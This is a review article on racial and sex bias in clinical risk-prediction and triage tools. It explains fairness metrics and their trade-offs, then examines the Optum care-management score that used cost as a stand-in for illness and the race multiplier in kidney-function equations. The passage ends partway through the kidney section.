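# Racial and sex bias in clinical risk-prediction and triage models: a review of the evidence

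## How clinical risk and triage models work, and what bias in them means

A clinical risk-prediction model is a formula or trained program that estimates a patient's chance of having a condition or developing one later. Hospitals use these estimates to decide who needs more tests and who can go home, and insurers use them to choose members for extra care. Triage means sorting patients by urgency to decide whom staff see first. In American emergency departments, a nurse usually does this using the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Hospitals have begun testing large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and respond to written prompts, to help these nurses.

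Researchers have found that some of these tools serve patients differently by race or sex. Bias is hard to define precisely because a tool can treat two groups alike by one reasonable measure and very differently by another.

### From a patient's record to a score

Clinical risk models estimate whether a patient has a condition now (diagnostic models) or will have some outcome later (prognostic models). Familiar examples include the Framingham score for heart disease and the FRAX score for fractures. Researchers publish thousands of new models a year, according to *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), which sets out what a study of such a model should report.

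The first step in *Developing clinical prediction models*, a guide by Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024), is to decide, before using any data, whom the model is for, what it should predict, where it will run, who will use it and which decision it will inform. For example, a hospital might want to predict which adults arriving with a fever will become dangerously ill, so that an emergency doctor can keep them in overnight. The developers collect old records of feverish adults. Each record supplies inputs (age, heart rate, blood tests) and a label, the outcome they train the model to predict. Here the label might be a transfer to intensive care within two days. Training is a search for the combination of inputs that best reproduces the labels. Regression, the older method, produces an equation that anyone can read. More flexible machine-learning methods often produce no simple equation, and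 Collins and colleagues warn that sometimes even the list of inputs remains unclear.

The model gives each new patient a risk score, such as 12%. The hospital then needs a threshold score above which the software flags the patient. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025) point out in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* that thresholds are often somewhat arbitrary. The doctor may then follow the flag or ignore it.

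The hospital wants to predict dangerous illness, but its records show transfers to intensive care. A transfer is a proxy, meaning a recorded quantity used in place of one that wasn't recorded. It depends on free beds and doctors' judgement as well as on illness. If doctors transfer one group less readily than another at the same level of illness, a model trained on transfers will reproduce that difference. The best-known case of a bad proxy is a care-management algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their illness.

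### What the records mean by race and sex

Most findings about bias in these tools compare groups by recorded race and sex, so they depend on how those records were made. The race in a medical record is a category someone picked from a list. US federal standards prefer that patients identify themselves, as *Statistical Accuracy of Administratively Recorded Race/Ethnicity in the Military Health System* notes, but clerks have sometimes gone by a patient's surname or appearance, according to *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*. The same article cites a small survey at two New York City clinics, where 33% of respondents at one and 22% at the other identified themselves differently from their record.

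Children's records have the same problem. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* compared records from three health systems with the answers of 4,333 parents or guardians. Race was wrong for as many as 1 in 5 children in one system and 1 in 9 in the other two, and missing for 2% to 10%.

These errors affect some groups more than others. Klinger and colleagues, cited in *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems*, compared records with self-report and found that the records correctly identified only 70.9% of Black patients, though they seldom labelled anyone else as Black. An audit that relies on such records would fail to count nearly a third of Black patients as Black, which will usually make a real gap between groups look smaller. Excluding patients whose race is missing, or estimating it, can also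 introduce bias.

Even when race and sex are recorded accurately, neither is a simple biological measurement. In *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Rountree, Lin and colleagues argue that self-reported race is a social category, and that studies that don't say so invite readers to mistake a difference between racial groups for a biological one. Sex is partly biological, but the sex field also reflects the effects of gender, such as the work people do or how seriously a doctor takes their complaint. Rountree and colleagues note that these effects may be the actual cause of what the data show. The weight a model gives to "Black" or "female" reflects whatever was correlated with that entry in the training data, including insurance, neighbourhood and past treatment.

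### Where bias gets in

Bias can enter at several stages between patient care and the finished model. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a review of models built on electronic health records, groups types of bias by stage.

Measurement bias occurs when the error in a recorded input or label differs between groups. It usually enters when staff or devices collect the data. Suppose nurses record women's pain as two points lower than the women report. A model for appendicitis that uses pain but not sex as an input will then underestimate women's risk. An error in the label is worse, because the model learns to reproduce it and later checks against the same label won't reveal it.

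Selection bias arises when the patients in the data differ from the patients the model will be used on. Developers can introduce it when they assemble the dataset, and doctors can introduce it earlier, when they decide whom to test. For example, a county hospital might buy a stroke model from a private clinic whose few Black patients were mostly young and well insured. If the county hospital's Black patients are older and poorer, it can't infer much about how well the model will work for them from its performance at the clinic. In a real example from Efthimiou and colleagues, unrelated to race or sex, only about 20% of people with schizophrenia spectrum disorders would qualify for a typical clinical trial, and the rest had a higher risk of hospital admission with psychosis. A model built on trial data could therefore understate the risk in ordinary practice.

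Confounding bias is a misleading association produced by a third factor linked to both the group and the outcome. According to Chen and colleagues, it can arise during both data collection and training. For example, if most Black families in a town live beside a motorway where traffic fumes trigger asthma attacks, a developer might train a model using race but not address. The model would then attribute the effect of the fumes to race, overestimating the risk for a Black child who lives in the hills and underestimating it for a white child who lives beside the motorway.

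The review lists three further types: implicit bias (prejudice already present in the data), algorithmic bias (a method that creates or magnifies a skew) and temporal bias (old records that reflect outdated practice). These overlap considerably with the other types. For instance, the example of the nurses and pain could equally illustrate implicit bias.

### Three standards that can disagree

Calling a model biased requires a standard that it fails to meet. One such standard is calibration within groups, which means that predicted risk matches observed risk in each group separately. Among patients scored at 20% in any group, about 20% should have the outcome. Without calibration within groups, a decision-maker has a reason to interpret the same score differently depending on the person's group (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk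 Scores*).

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the model flags, and the false-negative rate is the share it misses. Equal sensitivity across groups means that the model is equally likely to flag a patient with the condition, whichever group the patient belongs to.

A model is counterfactually invariant if its output stays the same when only the patient's group changes. The term comes from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), which uses it for models that pass a stress test in which researchers change a part of the input that should be irrelevant. In a counterfactual audit, researchers run the model on two versions of one case that differ only in, say, the word "male" or "female". The flip rate is the share of these pairs in which the decision changes.

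An invented score with just two levels, 60% risk and 10% risk, shows how these come apart. The hospital flags everyone at 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Scored at 60% | 400, of whom 240 are ill | 100, of whom 60 are ill |
| Scored at 10% | 600, of whom 60 are ill | 900, of whom 90 are ill |
| All ill patients | 300 | 150 |
| Ill and flagged | 240 (80%) | 60 (40%) |
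| Ill and missed | 60 (20%) | 90 (60%) |
| Not ill but flagged | 160 of 700 (23%) | 40 of 850 (5%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated. In both groups, 60% of patients with a score of 60% are ill, as are 10% of those with a score of 10%. Yet it misses 20% of the ill patients in group A and 60% of those in group B. If the score depends on a single blood test and takes no account of group, it also passes the counterfactual audit, because changing the group on a patient's record doesn't change the score. It then meets two standards of fairness but fails the third, because ill patients in group B are three times as likely to be missed.

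Nothing is wrong with the arithmetic or the data. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why some such gap has to appear. Write p for the share of a group that is ill, and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flagged patients who are ill. In any group, the ill and flagged make up p × sensitivity of the total, and the flagged who are not ill make up (1 − p) × the false-positive rate. The second quantity divided by the first must equal (1 − PPV) / PPV. Rearranged, that gives

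false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity.

The false-positive rate is 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.8, or 23%, for group A and 0.15/0.85 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.4, or 5%, for group B. If two groups have the same PPV but different p, their sensitivity and false-positive rate cannot both match. Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had criticized it for unequal error rates, and its defenders replied that it was calibrated. Both were right, because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data had reoffended, so a calibrated tool could not also have equal error rates.

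Kleinberg and colleagues proved a version for scores with any number of levels. Alongside calibration, they required that ill patients have the same average score in each group, and likewise for patients who are not ill. (In the example, ill patients average 50% in group A and 30% in group B.) All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have the same rate of disease, and an equal rate doesn't guarantee that they will. The conditions can hold approximately only if the data are close to one of these two situations. The theorem applies equally to risks that a nurse assigns by eye.

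Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, showed that a calibrated score can sometimes equalise one type of error between groups, though not both. Their method takes the group with the lower error and replaces the scores of randomly chosen members with the group's average. In the example, the hospital would have to give all 1,000 patients in group A the same score, 30%, to bring the average score of ill patients in that group down to group B's 30%. The scores would be calibrated, and ill patients would have the same average score in both groups, but the scores would be useless to group A and nobody in group B would be better off. Pleiss and colleagues themselves call the method unsatisfactory, especially for health care.

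*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) instead requires calibrated scores, but equal error rates only for the yes-or-no decisions made from them. This avoids the conflict in the theorem because flagged patients in the two groups can then differ in average risk. They cannot differ under a two-level score, where every flagged patient has the same 60% risk, so the approach can work only for scores with more than two levels.

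Counterfactual invariance is separate from this conflict, and a model can fail it while passing the others. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, found a language model whose triage levels matched hospital admission rates about equally well for both sexes but often changed when they swapped the patient's sex. The standard is harder to apply to race, because a patient's race has shaped much of the record beyond the word that states it. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, ask what it would mean for Bob, an imaginary Black defendant, to have been white, including whether he would have had white parents or grandparents, or grown up on the same street. They leave the question open, as does the literature they cite. Another objection applies to sex, since some diseases differ between men and women and a model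 that ignored this would be less accurate for both.

Anthis and Veitch's work can help in choosing between standards. They study cases where group membership has no real effect on the outcome, so the whole association between the two comes from how the data were collected. If the label is measured with error, a counterfactually fair model flags the same share of each group. If selection into the data depends on the outcome, a counterfactually fair model has equal error rates. Their example is a dataset of laboratory tests that is more likely to include people with the disease and people of a certain social standing. If selection depends on the inputs instead, calibration is the right test. The choice of standard therefore depends on what went wrong with the data, which may not be possible to determine from the data alone. Calibration and sensitivity are both measured against the label, so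 a model can be well calibrated to a label that is wrong.

### Performance, care and harm

Differences between groups in a model's performance, in the care patients get, and in harm are separate findings. Studies often measure only performance and leave readers to assume the other two.

Calling a gap between groups of patients a bias requires evidence beyond the gap itself. Perets, Stagno and colleagues, in *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*, excluded 45 studies from their review because these showed differences between groups without showing that bias was involved. In the invented score, the unequal sensitivity comes entirely from how risk is distributed in the two groups.

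Whether unequal performance leads to unequal care depends on how people use the score. If a nurse re-examines every unflagged patient and finds most of those who are ill, the gap may become small. Users can also create a gap where the model has none because, as Pleiss and colleagues note, they may treat equal scores differently depending on a patient's group. Which errors do the most harm depends on what a high score leads to. In the criminal justice setting Chouldechova studies, it usually leads to a harsher penalty, so the people harmed are those wrongly scored as high risk. In a hospital, it usually leads to extra attention, so the patients harmed most are the ill ones the model missed.

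Harm from a model means worse patient outcomes, such as deaths, complications, or treatment that came too late to work. Matos and colleagues collected 62 measures of fairness and criticize the existing ones for not capturing these outcomes. The size of a performance gap between groups also doesn't establish how much it matters. They compare two models by the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A model that scores 0.90 in one group and 0.80 in another has the same gap as one that scores 0.70 and 0.60, but the clinical meaning may be very different. They would rather require a minimum acceptable performance for every group than pursue parity regardless of the consequences.

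Only one of the 62 measures dealt with clinical usefulness. It builds on net benefit, which counts the ill patients flagged and subtracts the false alarms at a discount. The discount depends on the risk at which a doctor would act. A doctor who would act at a 20% risk accepts four false alarms for each true case, so each false alarm counts as a quarter. For the invented score, net benefit per 1,000 patients is 240 − 160/4 = 200 in group A and 60 − 40/4 = 50 in group B. Group B gains far less, partly because fewer of its members are ill. But flagging all of group B, which would raise its sensitivity to 100%, gives 150 − 850/4, or about −63, which is worse than having no score at all. At that threshold, the hospital's best use of this score leaves unflagged the 90 ill patients in group B who scored 10%. To help them, the hospital would need a new input that distinguishes them from the 810 others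 with the same score.

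## The care-management algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes for patients with complicated illnesses. A woman with diabetes, heart failure and failing kidneys might get a nurse who phones her between visits and a prompt appointment when her ankles swell. Nurses and appointment slots are expensive, so the programmes have few places, and health systems rely heavily on commercial risk scores to choose who gets them. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

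*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in Science by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues in October 2019, showed that one of the most widely used risk scores favoured white patients. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The paper did not name the product, but GovTech's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* identified it as Impact Pro, which Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, sells to hospitals. Outside researchers can rarely examine the inside of a commercial model, but this team had the score's inputs, its label and the patients' later health, so they could measure the gap and trace its cause.

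### How one hospital used the score

The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims data on each patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. It predicts the patient's total medical spending in the following year, and hospitals treat that prediction as a measure of need.

At the large academic hospital in the study, the software automatically identified every patient who scored above the 97th percentile as a candidate for the care-management programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their primary care doctor background information and a prompt to consider enrolling them.

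Obermeyer and colleagues studied the hospital's primary care patients from 2013 to 2015 whose insurance contracts made the hospital bear some of the financial risk of their care. The main sample was 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified only as white. Their average age was 51. Commercial plans insured 71% of them, and Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65, insured the rest.

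### Sicker at the same score

The team tested the score for calibration by race, the fairness standard closest to how the hospital used it. They compared the score with patients' health and the cost of their care in the following year.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients' conditions were also more severe at equal scores, with higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes, poorer kidney function, more anaemia and higher cholesterol. The gap in systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg, and the gap in HbA1c, a blood test of average sugar levels, was 0.6 percentage points. The team did not count deaths, but projected from earlier trials and long-term studies that gaps this large would mean differences in death rates of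 7.6% and 30% respectively.

The researchers also used a simulation to estimate how the gap affected places on the programme. They replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile of risk scores, the cutoff for automatic identification, with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients on either side of the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

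The 46.5% figure comes from a simulation that used the illnesses patients turned out to have in the year the score was meant to predict, which no model could know in advance. When the team later trained a model to predict illness, Black patients made up 26.7% of its top group. The 46.5% figure is therefore a good measure of the disparity, but it doesn't reliably predict what a repaired score would achieve.

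### Why an accurate cost prediction was biased on health

Black and white patients with similar scores later had similar costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the product against cost, the outcome it was trained to predict, would have concluded that it treated the two groups alike.

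Both results can be true because spending depends on the care people get as well as the care they need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. Among patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference was $1,144. Black patients also had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more spending on emergency visits and dialysis.

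An invented example shows how this gets into a score that doesn't use race. Two men of 60, one Black and one white, have the same four illnesses. The white man sees a cardiologist twice a year and has a knee operation. The Black man lives two bus rides from the clinic, can't easily take time off work, and skips most of his appointments. At the end of the year, his claims come to $8,000 and the white man's to $10,000. In the training records, people who spent less one year usually spent less the next, so the model predicts a lower cost for the Black man. The prediction is correct, because he still has trouble getting to appointments. But the hospital uses it as a measure of his health and ranks him below a man who is no sicker. To get the same score, he would need a fifth illness or a crisis expensive enough to make up the difference. Across thousands of patients, this produces the pattern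 in the study, where Black patients are sicker than white patients with the same score.

Deleting race from the inputs doesn't prevent this bias, because the insurance claims already record what care each patient received. Better data or methods wouldn't prevent it either, because a model that predicts spending more accurately also reproduces the spending gap between equally ill people more accurately.

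A hospital that compared only average scores would also have missed the bias, because Black patients in the sample scored slightly higher than white patients (the 52nd percentile against the 50th). Their average costs were 12% higher ($8,442 against $7,540), but they had 58% more active chronic illnesses.

Obermeyer and colleagues could not say exactly why Black patients received less care. Poverty is one likely reason, since even insured patients may lack transport, time off work or childcare. Race can also affect care more directly, through discrimination or mistrust. Obermeyer and colleagues cite an experiment in Oakland that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients with a Black doctor took up significantly more of the preventive care offered.

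This is measurement bias in the label, which Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, and others call label bias. Insurers record spending very accurately, so the error appears only when someone uses spending to stand for illness, and its size depends on the patient's race.

The manufacturer had ordinary reasons for predicting cost. Care-management programmes exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries compared the accuracy of ten widely used scores by how well they predicted cost. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer himself said that cost summarises a patient's needs efficiently, is available in many datasets and needs no cleaning.

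### Changing the label

To test how much the choice of label mattered, the team trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the remaining third. All three used the same method and left out race. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table shows what share of each outcome was accounted for by the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile, and how many of those patients were Black.

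| Label the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Models that predict total cost and models that predict chronic conditions perform similarly by the usual measures. If a hospital switched from the first to the second, the patients in its highest-scoring group would account for a somewhat smaller share of spending, a somewhat larger share of illness and almost the same share of avoidable costs. But the proportion of Black patients in that group would nearly double, a change that a developer comparing the models on accuracy alone would have had little reason to notice.

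AEquity, a method for choosing labels before training a finished model, also supported using active chronic conditions rather than total cost. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes the method, which compares how learnable the data are for each group. High-risk Black and white patients differed markedly on this measure when the label was total cost, but the difference was not statistically significant when the label was active chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, the groups still differed.

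After their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. The manufacturer found the same bias, with Black patients having 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients at equal scores. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, an 84% reduction.

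This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the gap, since the researchers changed nothing else. It is weaker evidence of how the change would affect patients. The improvement was measured by a count of chronic conditions, and the new label included a measure of health, so some improvement was to be expected. The experiment also used stored data. In 2019 the researchers, who were working with the company unpaid, still only hoped to bring the change into a future version of the product.

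Some organisations have claims data and little else, so they can't easily change the label. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, looked for a way to improve a score that still predicts cost. Their answer was to remove inputs. Developers usually assume that an extra input can only help, and for predicting the label that is roughly true. For predicting what the label stands for, it can be false. Suppose we measure error as the average squared distance between the prediction and the patient's true need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved that adding inputs changes this error by

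V − 2K.

V is the extra variation that the new inputs create in the predictions for patients whose other recorded data are the same. K is the covariance between those predictions and true need among the same patients, or how much the two rise and fall together. Since V can't be negative, if K is zero or below, any new input that changes the predictions makes them worse as predictions of need, even if it improves them as predictions of cost. Past spending may be such an input. Between two patients with identical diagnoses, the one who spent more last year will probably spend more next year, but that may only be because he lives near a good specialist.

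They tried this on the synthetic dataset that Obermeyer's team had released, which resembles the real records without exposing any patient. Two models predicted cost, one from all 150 inputs and the other from only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model enrolled more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. Because the smaller model also left out race, age and sex, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from dropping past spending alone.

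### Whether doctors made up the difference

UnitedHealth's defence was that nobody should use the score by itself. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the company called it one of many pieces of information for choosing patients, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient. This is reasonable in principle, because doctors who noticed that some of their Black patients were sicker than their scores suggested could enrol them anyway.

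The researchers could check this because they had records of who joined the programme. Enrolled patients made up 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of them were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same share of patients from each percentile of the score but picked them at random, 18.3% would have been Black. The researchers describe the difference as doctors correcting a small part of the bias, but by their own test it could easily be due to chance (P = 0.83). Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each percentile would have raised the Black share to 26.9%. Ignoring the original score and enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised it to 29.2%.

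Doctors did not fully control enrolment, which also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether their insurance had been continuous. The simulations couldn't include every such factor. Still, this is the only direct evidence here on the company's defence, and it gives the defence little support.

### Illness, need and benefit

The case against the score relies largely on counts of chronic conditions. A count gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure, so two patients with four conditions each may differ greatly in how ill they are. This seems to matter to some extent, because the spending gap shrinks by about a third, from $1,801 to $1,144, when the comparison accounts for which illnesses patients have as well as how many. But most of the gap remains, and the blood tests and blood pressure readings don't depend on the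 count.

A count of recorded conditions also misses illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients see doctors less often, they probably have more undiagnosed illnesses, and the real gap in health is wider than the study found. A score trained on recorded conditions would then keep some of the original bias, although recorded illness is a better proxy than cost.

A harder objection is that the sickest patients may not benefit most from a nurse's phone calls. Someone with six stable conditions and a good doctor may gain less than someone with two conditions who doesn't know how to take her insulin. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge this. Finding the patients who would benefit most means estimating what the programme would do for each person, which is much harder than predicting who will be ill. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest need benefit most, and the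 study relies on the same assumption. It therefore shows that the hospital misjudged need, but it doesn't measure how much health Black patients lost as a result.

Total cost is unlikely to be the better guide to who benefits from these programmes, because they don't reduce spending overall and they increase some kinds, such as primary care. They work mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, so avoidable cost is a more sensible financial target. Black patients also made up a larger share of the top group under the model trained on avoidable cost (21.0%) than under the one trained on total cost (14.1%).

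Coots and colleagues argue that an algorithm is fair if it has good effects on people's lives, and they criticise attempts to equalise selection rates or error rates between groups. In lung cancer screening, for example, equal rates would mean scanning some low-risk people whom the scan would harm more than help. Their criticism doesn't apply to the repair tried here, because Obermeyer and colleagues set no quota and used the same threshold for everyone. They changed what the score estimated, which changed the racial make-up of the top group.

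A direct measure of benefit could also have label bias. Coots and colleagues describe a model that predicts how many years of life a person would gain from lung cancer screening. Black Americans have a shorter life expectancy on average, partly because of income and where they live. Using predicted years gained to decide whom to screen could therefore mean offering them less screening because of those disadvantages.

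### One hospital and one product

Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst who spoke to Fierce Healthcare, objected that the study covered a single academic medical centre. She asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it, since good practice combines several sources of information. The manufacturer's replication found the same gap in health at equal scores among 3.7 million patients nationwide, so the gap came from the score and not from one hospital's use of it. How many patients lost a place in the programme because of the gap depended on each hospital's thresholds and its doctors' decisions, and the study had data on those from only one hospital.

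It is less clear whether other companies' scores share the problem. Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, examined two scores from Milliman, the actuarial firm they work for. Both scores predict cost, as Impact Pro did, but neither uses past costs as an input, and both make limited use of procedure codes. They used Medicare records for 135,247 Black patients and an equal number of white patients with a similar spread of ages. Among patients in the top 3% on one of the scores, white patients averaged 21.7 chronic conditions and Black patients 21.5. Rode and Leida redrew the sample 10,000 times, and the gap in that group never exceeded 5%. They suggest that leaving out past costs helped prevent the bias, which fits what Zanger-Tishler and colleagues later found.

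Their own figures suggest that the scores may instead have passed because of who was in the sample. In the age-matched sample, the two groups had almost the same number of chronic conditions (9.4 for Black patients and 9.3 for white patients), and Black patients cost about 7% more. So the spending gap that biased Impact Pro was missing from these data, at least on average. One of the two Milliman models predicted cost almost perfectly for both groups and still showed no gap in illness, which would be hard to do if equally ill Black patients cost less. The scores might do worse among younger people with commercial insurance.

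The test could also have missed a real gap. The count of conditions came from insurance claims, so a patient who rarely saw a doctor would have had both low costs and few recorded illnesses. Rode and Leida had no blood tests to check against, and they note that undiagnosed illness could hide a bias. The result still shows that a score can predict cost without the large gap found in Impact Pro. However, the company was testing its own product, and its result can't replace a test on each population where a hospital plans to use the score.

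### What regulators and the industry did next

New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive on 25 October 2019, the date of the Science issue. They told the company to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it, and said the results were unlawful in New York even if unintentional. According to GovTech, UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed that the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do". The researchers had confirmed this, but they also attributed the bias to the model's being designed to predict cost. New York does not appear to have published an outcome.

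Eight other insurers, all among the largest, declined to comment to Scientific American, as did the Society of Actuaries. Two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Cory Booker, then wrote to five large health companies, the Federal Trade Commission and the agency that runs Medicare, according to *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*, from Wyden's office. They asked the companies to say by the end of the year whether they routinely audited their algorithms for bias, Fierce Healthcare reported in *Senators seek answers from CMS, private payers on potential racial bias*.

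In August 2022 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a broader inquiry. He asked hospital leaders to list every decision-making tool they used in clinical care, population health management, operations and payment, according to a summary by the law firm Mintz, *California Attorney General Probes Bias in Health Care Algorithms* (2022). Care-management scores fall under population health management. The request suggests that three years after the study, regulators still knew little about which scores hospitals were using.

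In 2019 Obermeyer said he hoped manufacturers would check their predictions for parity before a product reached patients. He discussed the industry's progress in June 2026 as the guest on *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast episode from the health policy organisation KFF. That November, Runquist's *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (2026) argued that hospitals were adopting AI faster than they were building the oversight needed to detect unequal treatment, while the federal government was narrowing its requirements. Runquist holds the executives who buy these tools responsible, and offers them a pre-purchase checklist and sample clauses for vendor contracts. He also notes that the evidence is most extensive on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups. The Obermeyer study has the same limit, since its main analysis compares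 only Black and white patients.

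## Kidney function equations and the use of race as an input

The care-management score was biased even though it left race out. The equations that American laboratories used for about two decades to estimate kidney function included a multiplier that raised every Black patient's result. Calculators for lung function, heart disease and childbirth made similar adjustments for race. Since 2020 medical societies have removed race from several of these tools, but some researchers have found that removing it from other models makes them less accurate for Black patients. This section starts with the kidney equations because researchers can check the estimates against a direct measurement and because the US transplant system has tried to compensate the patients whom the multiplier delayed.

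### Estimating kidney function from a blood test

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, in millilitres, scaled to a standard body size. A rate that stays below 60 counts as chronic kidney disease. Staff can measure GFR directly by infusing a chemical such as iothalamate and tracking how fast it leaves in the urine (*Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*). This is impractical for routine care, so laboratories report an estimate (eGFR), usually based on creatinine, a muscle waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood.

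A high creatinine level usually means that the kidneys are filtering slowly, but it can also mean that the body makes a lot of creatinine. The equations use age and sex to allow for this (women make less creatinine on average, which also distorts a score for liver transplants). Until 2021 the standard equations used race as well. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the 2009 equation from a research group called CKD-EPI has this form:

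eGFR = constant × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black.

Each year of age lowers the estimate by 0.7%, and a doubling of creatinine lowers it by 57%. Being recorded as Black raises it by 15.9%. A Black man therefore needs about 13% more creatinine in his blood than a white man of the same age to get the same estimate. The race term in MDRD, an older equation, raises the estimate by 21.2%.

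### Where the multiplier came from

Developers added race because Black participants in earlier studies had higher creatinine, on average, than other participants with the same measured GFR. The first adjustment, from 1999, relied on a few studies with small numbers of Black patients and on a false theory about creatinine, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026).

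The 2009 equation was based on better data, from 8,254 people with measured GFR, 31.5% of them Black. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, reported that the version with race was accurate on average for both Black and non-Black people in those data. So the difference in creatinine was real in these studies, but its cause remained unclear. Genes may explain part of it, since *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene* links higher creatinine to gene variants that are more common in people of African ancestry. But recorded race is a crude substitute for a genetic test, because many Black patients won't carry the variants.

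The adjustment may also not apply outside the United States. *No Race-Ethnicity Adjustment in CKD-EPI Equations Is Required* reported measured GFR in 100 people in Brazil, 61 of them African Brazilians, and concluded that the equations worked without the adjustment. The study is small, but it suggests that the multiplier describes the people in certain American studies and not Black people in general. There was also no sensible way to apply the equation to a patient with one Black parent and one white parent, whose result would rise or fall by about a seventh depending on which race was recorded.

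### Eighteen or 20.9

In the United States, an adult with failing kidneys can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their GFR falls to 20 or they start dialysis. Waiting time largely determines who gets the next kidney from a deceased donor. The wait averages three to five years.

Suppose two men of the same age have the same creatinine level, and the 2009 equation gives 18 before any adjustment for race. The white man's waiting time can start, but the Black man's result is multiplied by 1.159 to about 20.9, which is too high to qualify. His unadjusted result has to fall to 17.3 first. DocWire News' *Waitlist Eligibility and Racial Disparities in Access to Kidney Transplantation* summarised research that used patients' rates of decline to estimate that this took a median of half a year.

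The multiplier also mattered earlier in the disease. An unadjusted result of 55 indicates chronic kidney disease, but the multiplier raises it to 64, and a doctor might then see no reason to refer the patient to a kidney specialist. Black Americans are more than three times as likely as white Americans to develop kidney failure, so these delays affected the group most in need of early care.

### The 2021 equation

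In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force on the problem. Its members spent ten months comparing 26 ways of estimating GFR, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*. Some hospitals had already chosen the simplest one, keeping the 2009 equation and deleting the race multiplier. Inker and colleagues tested this against a new equation they had fitted without race, using data from 4,050 people with measured GFR, 579 of them Black. The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute.

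| Creatinine equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

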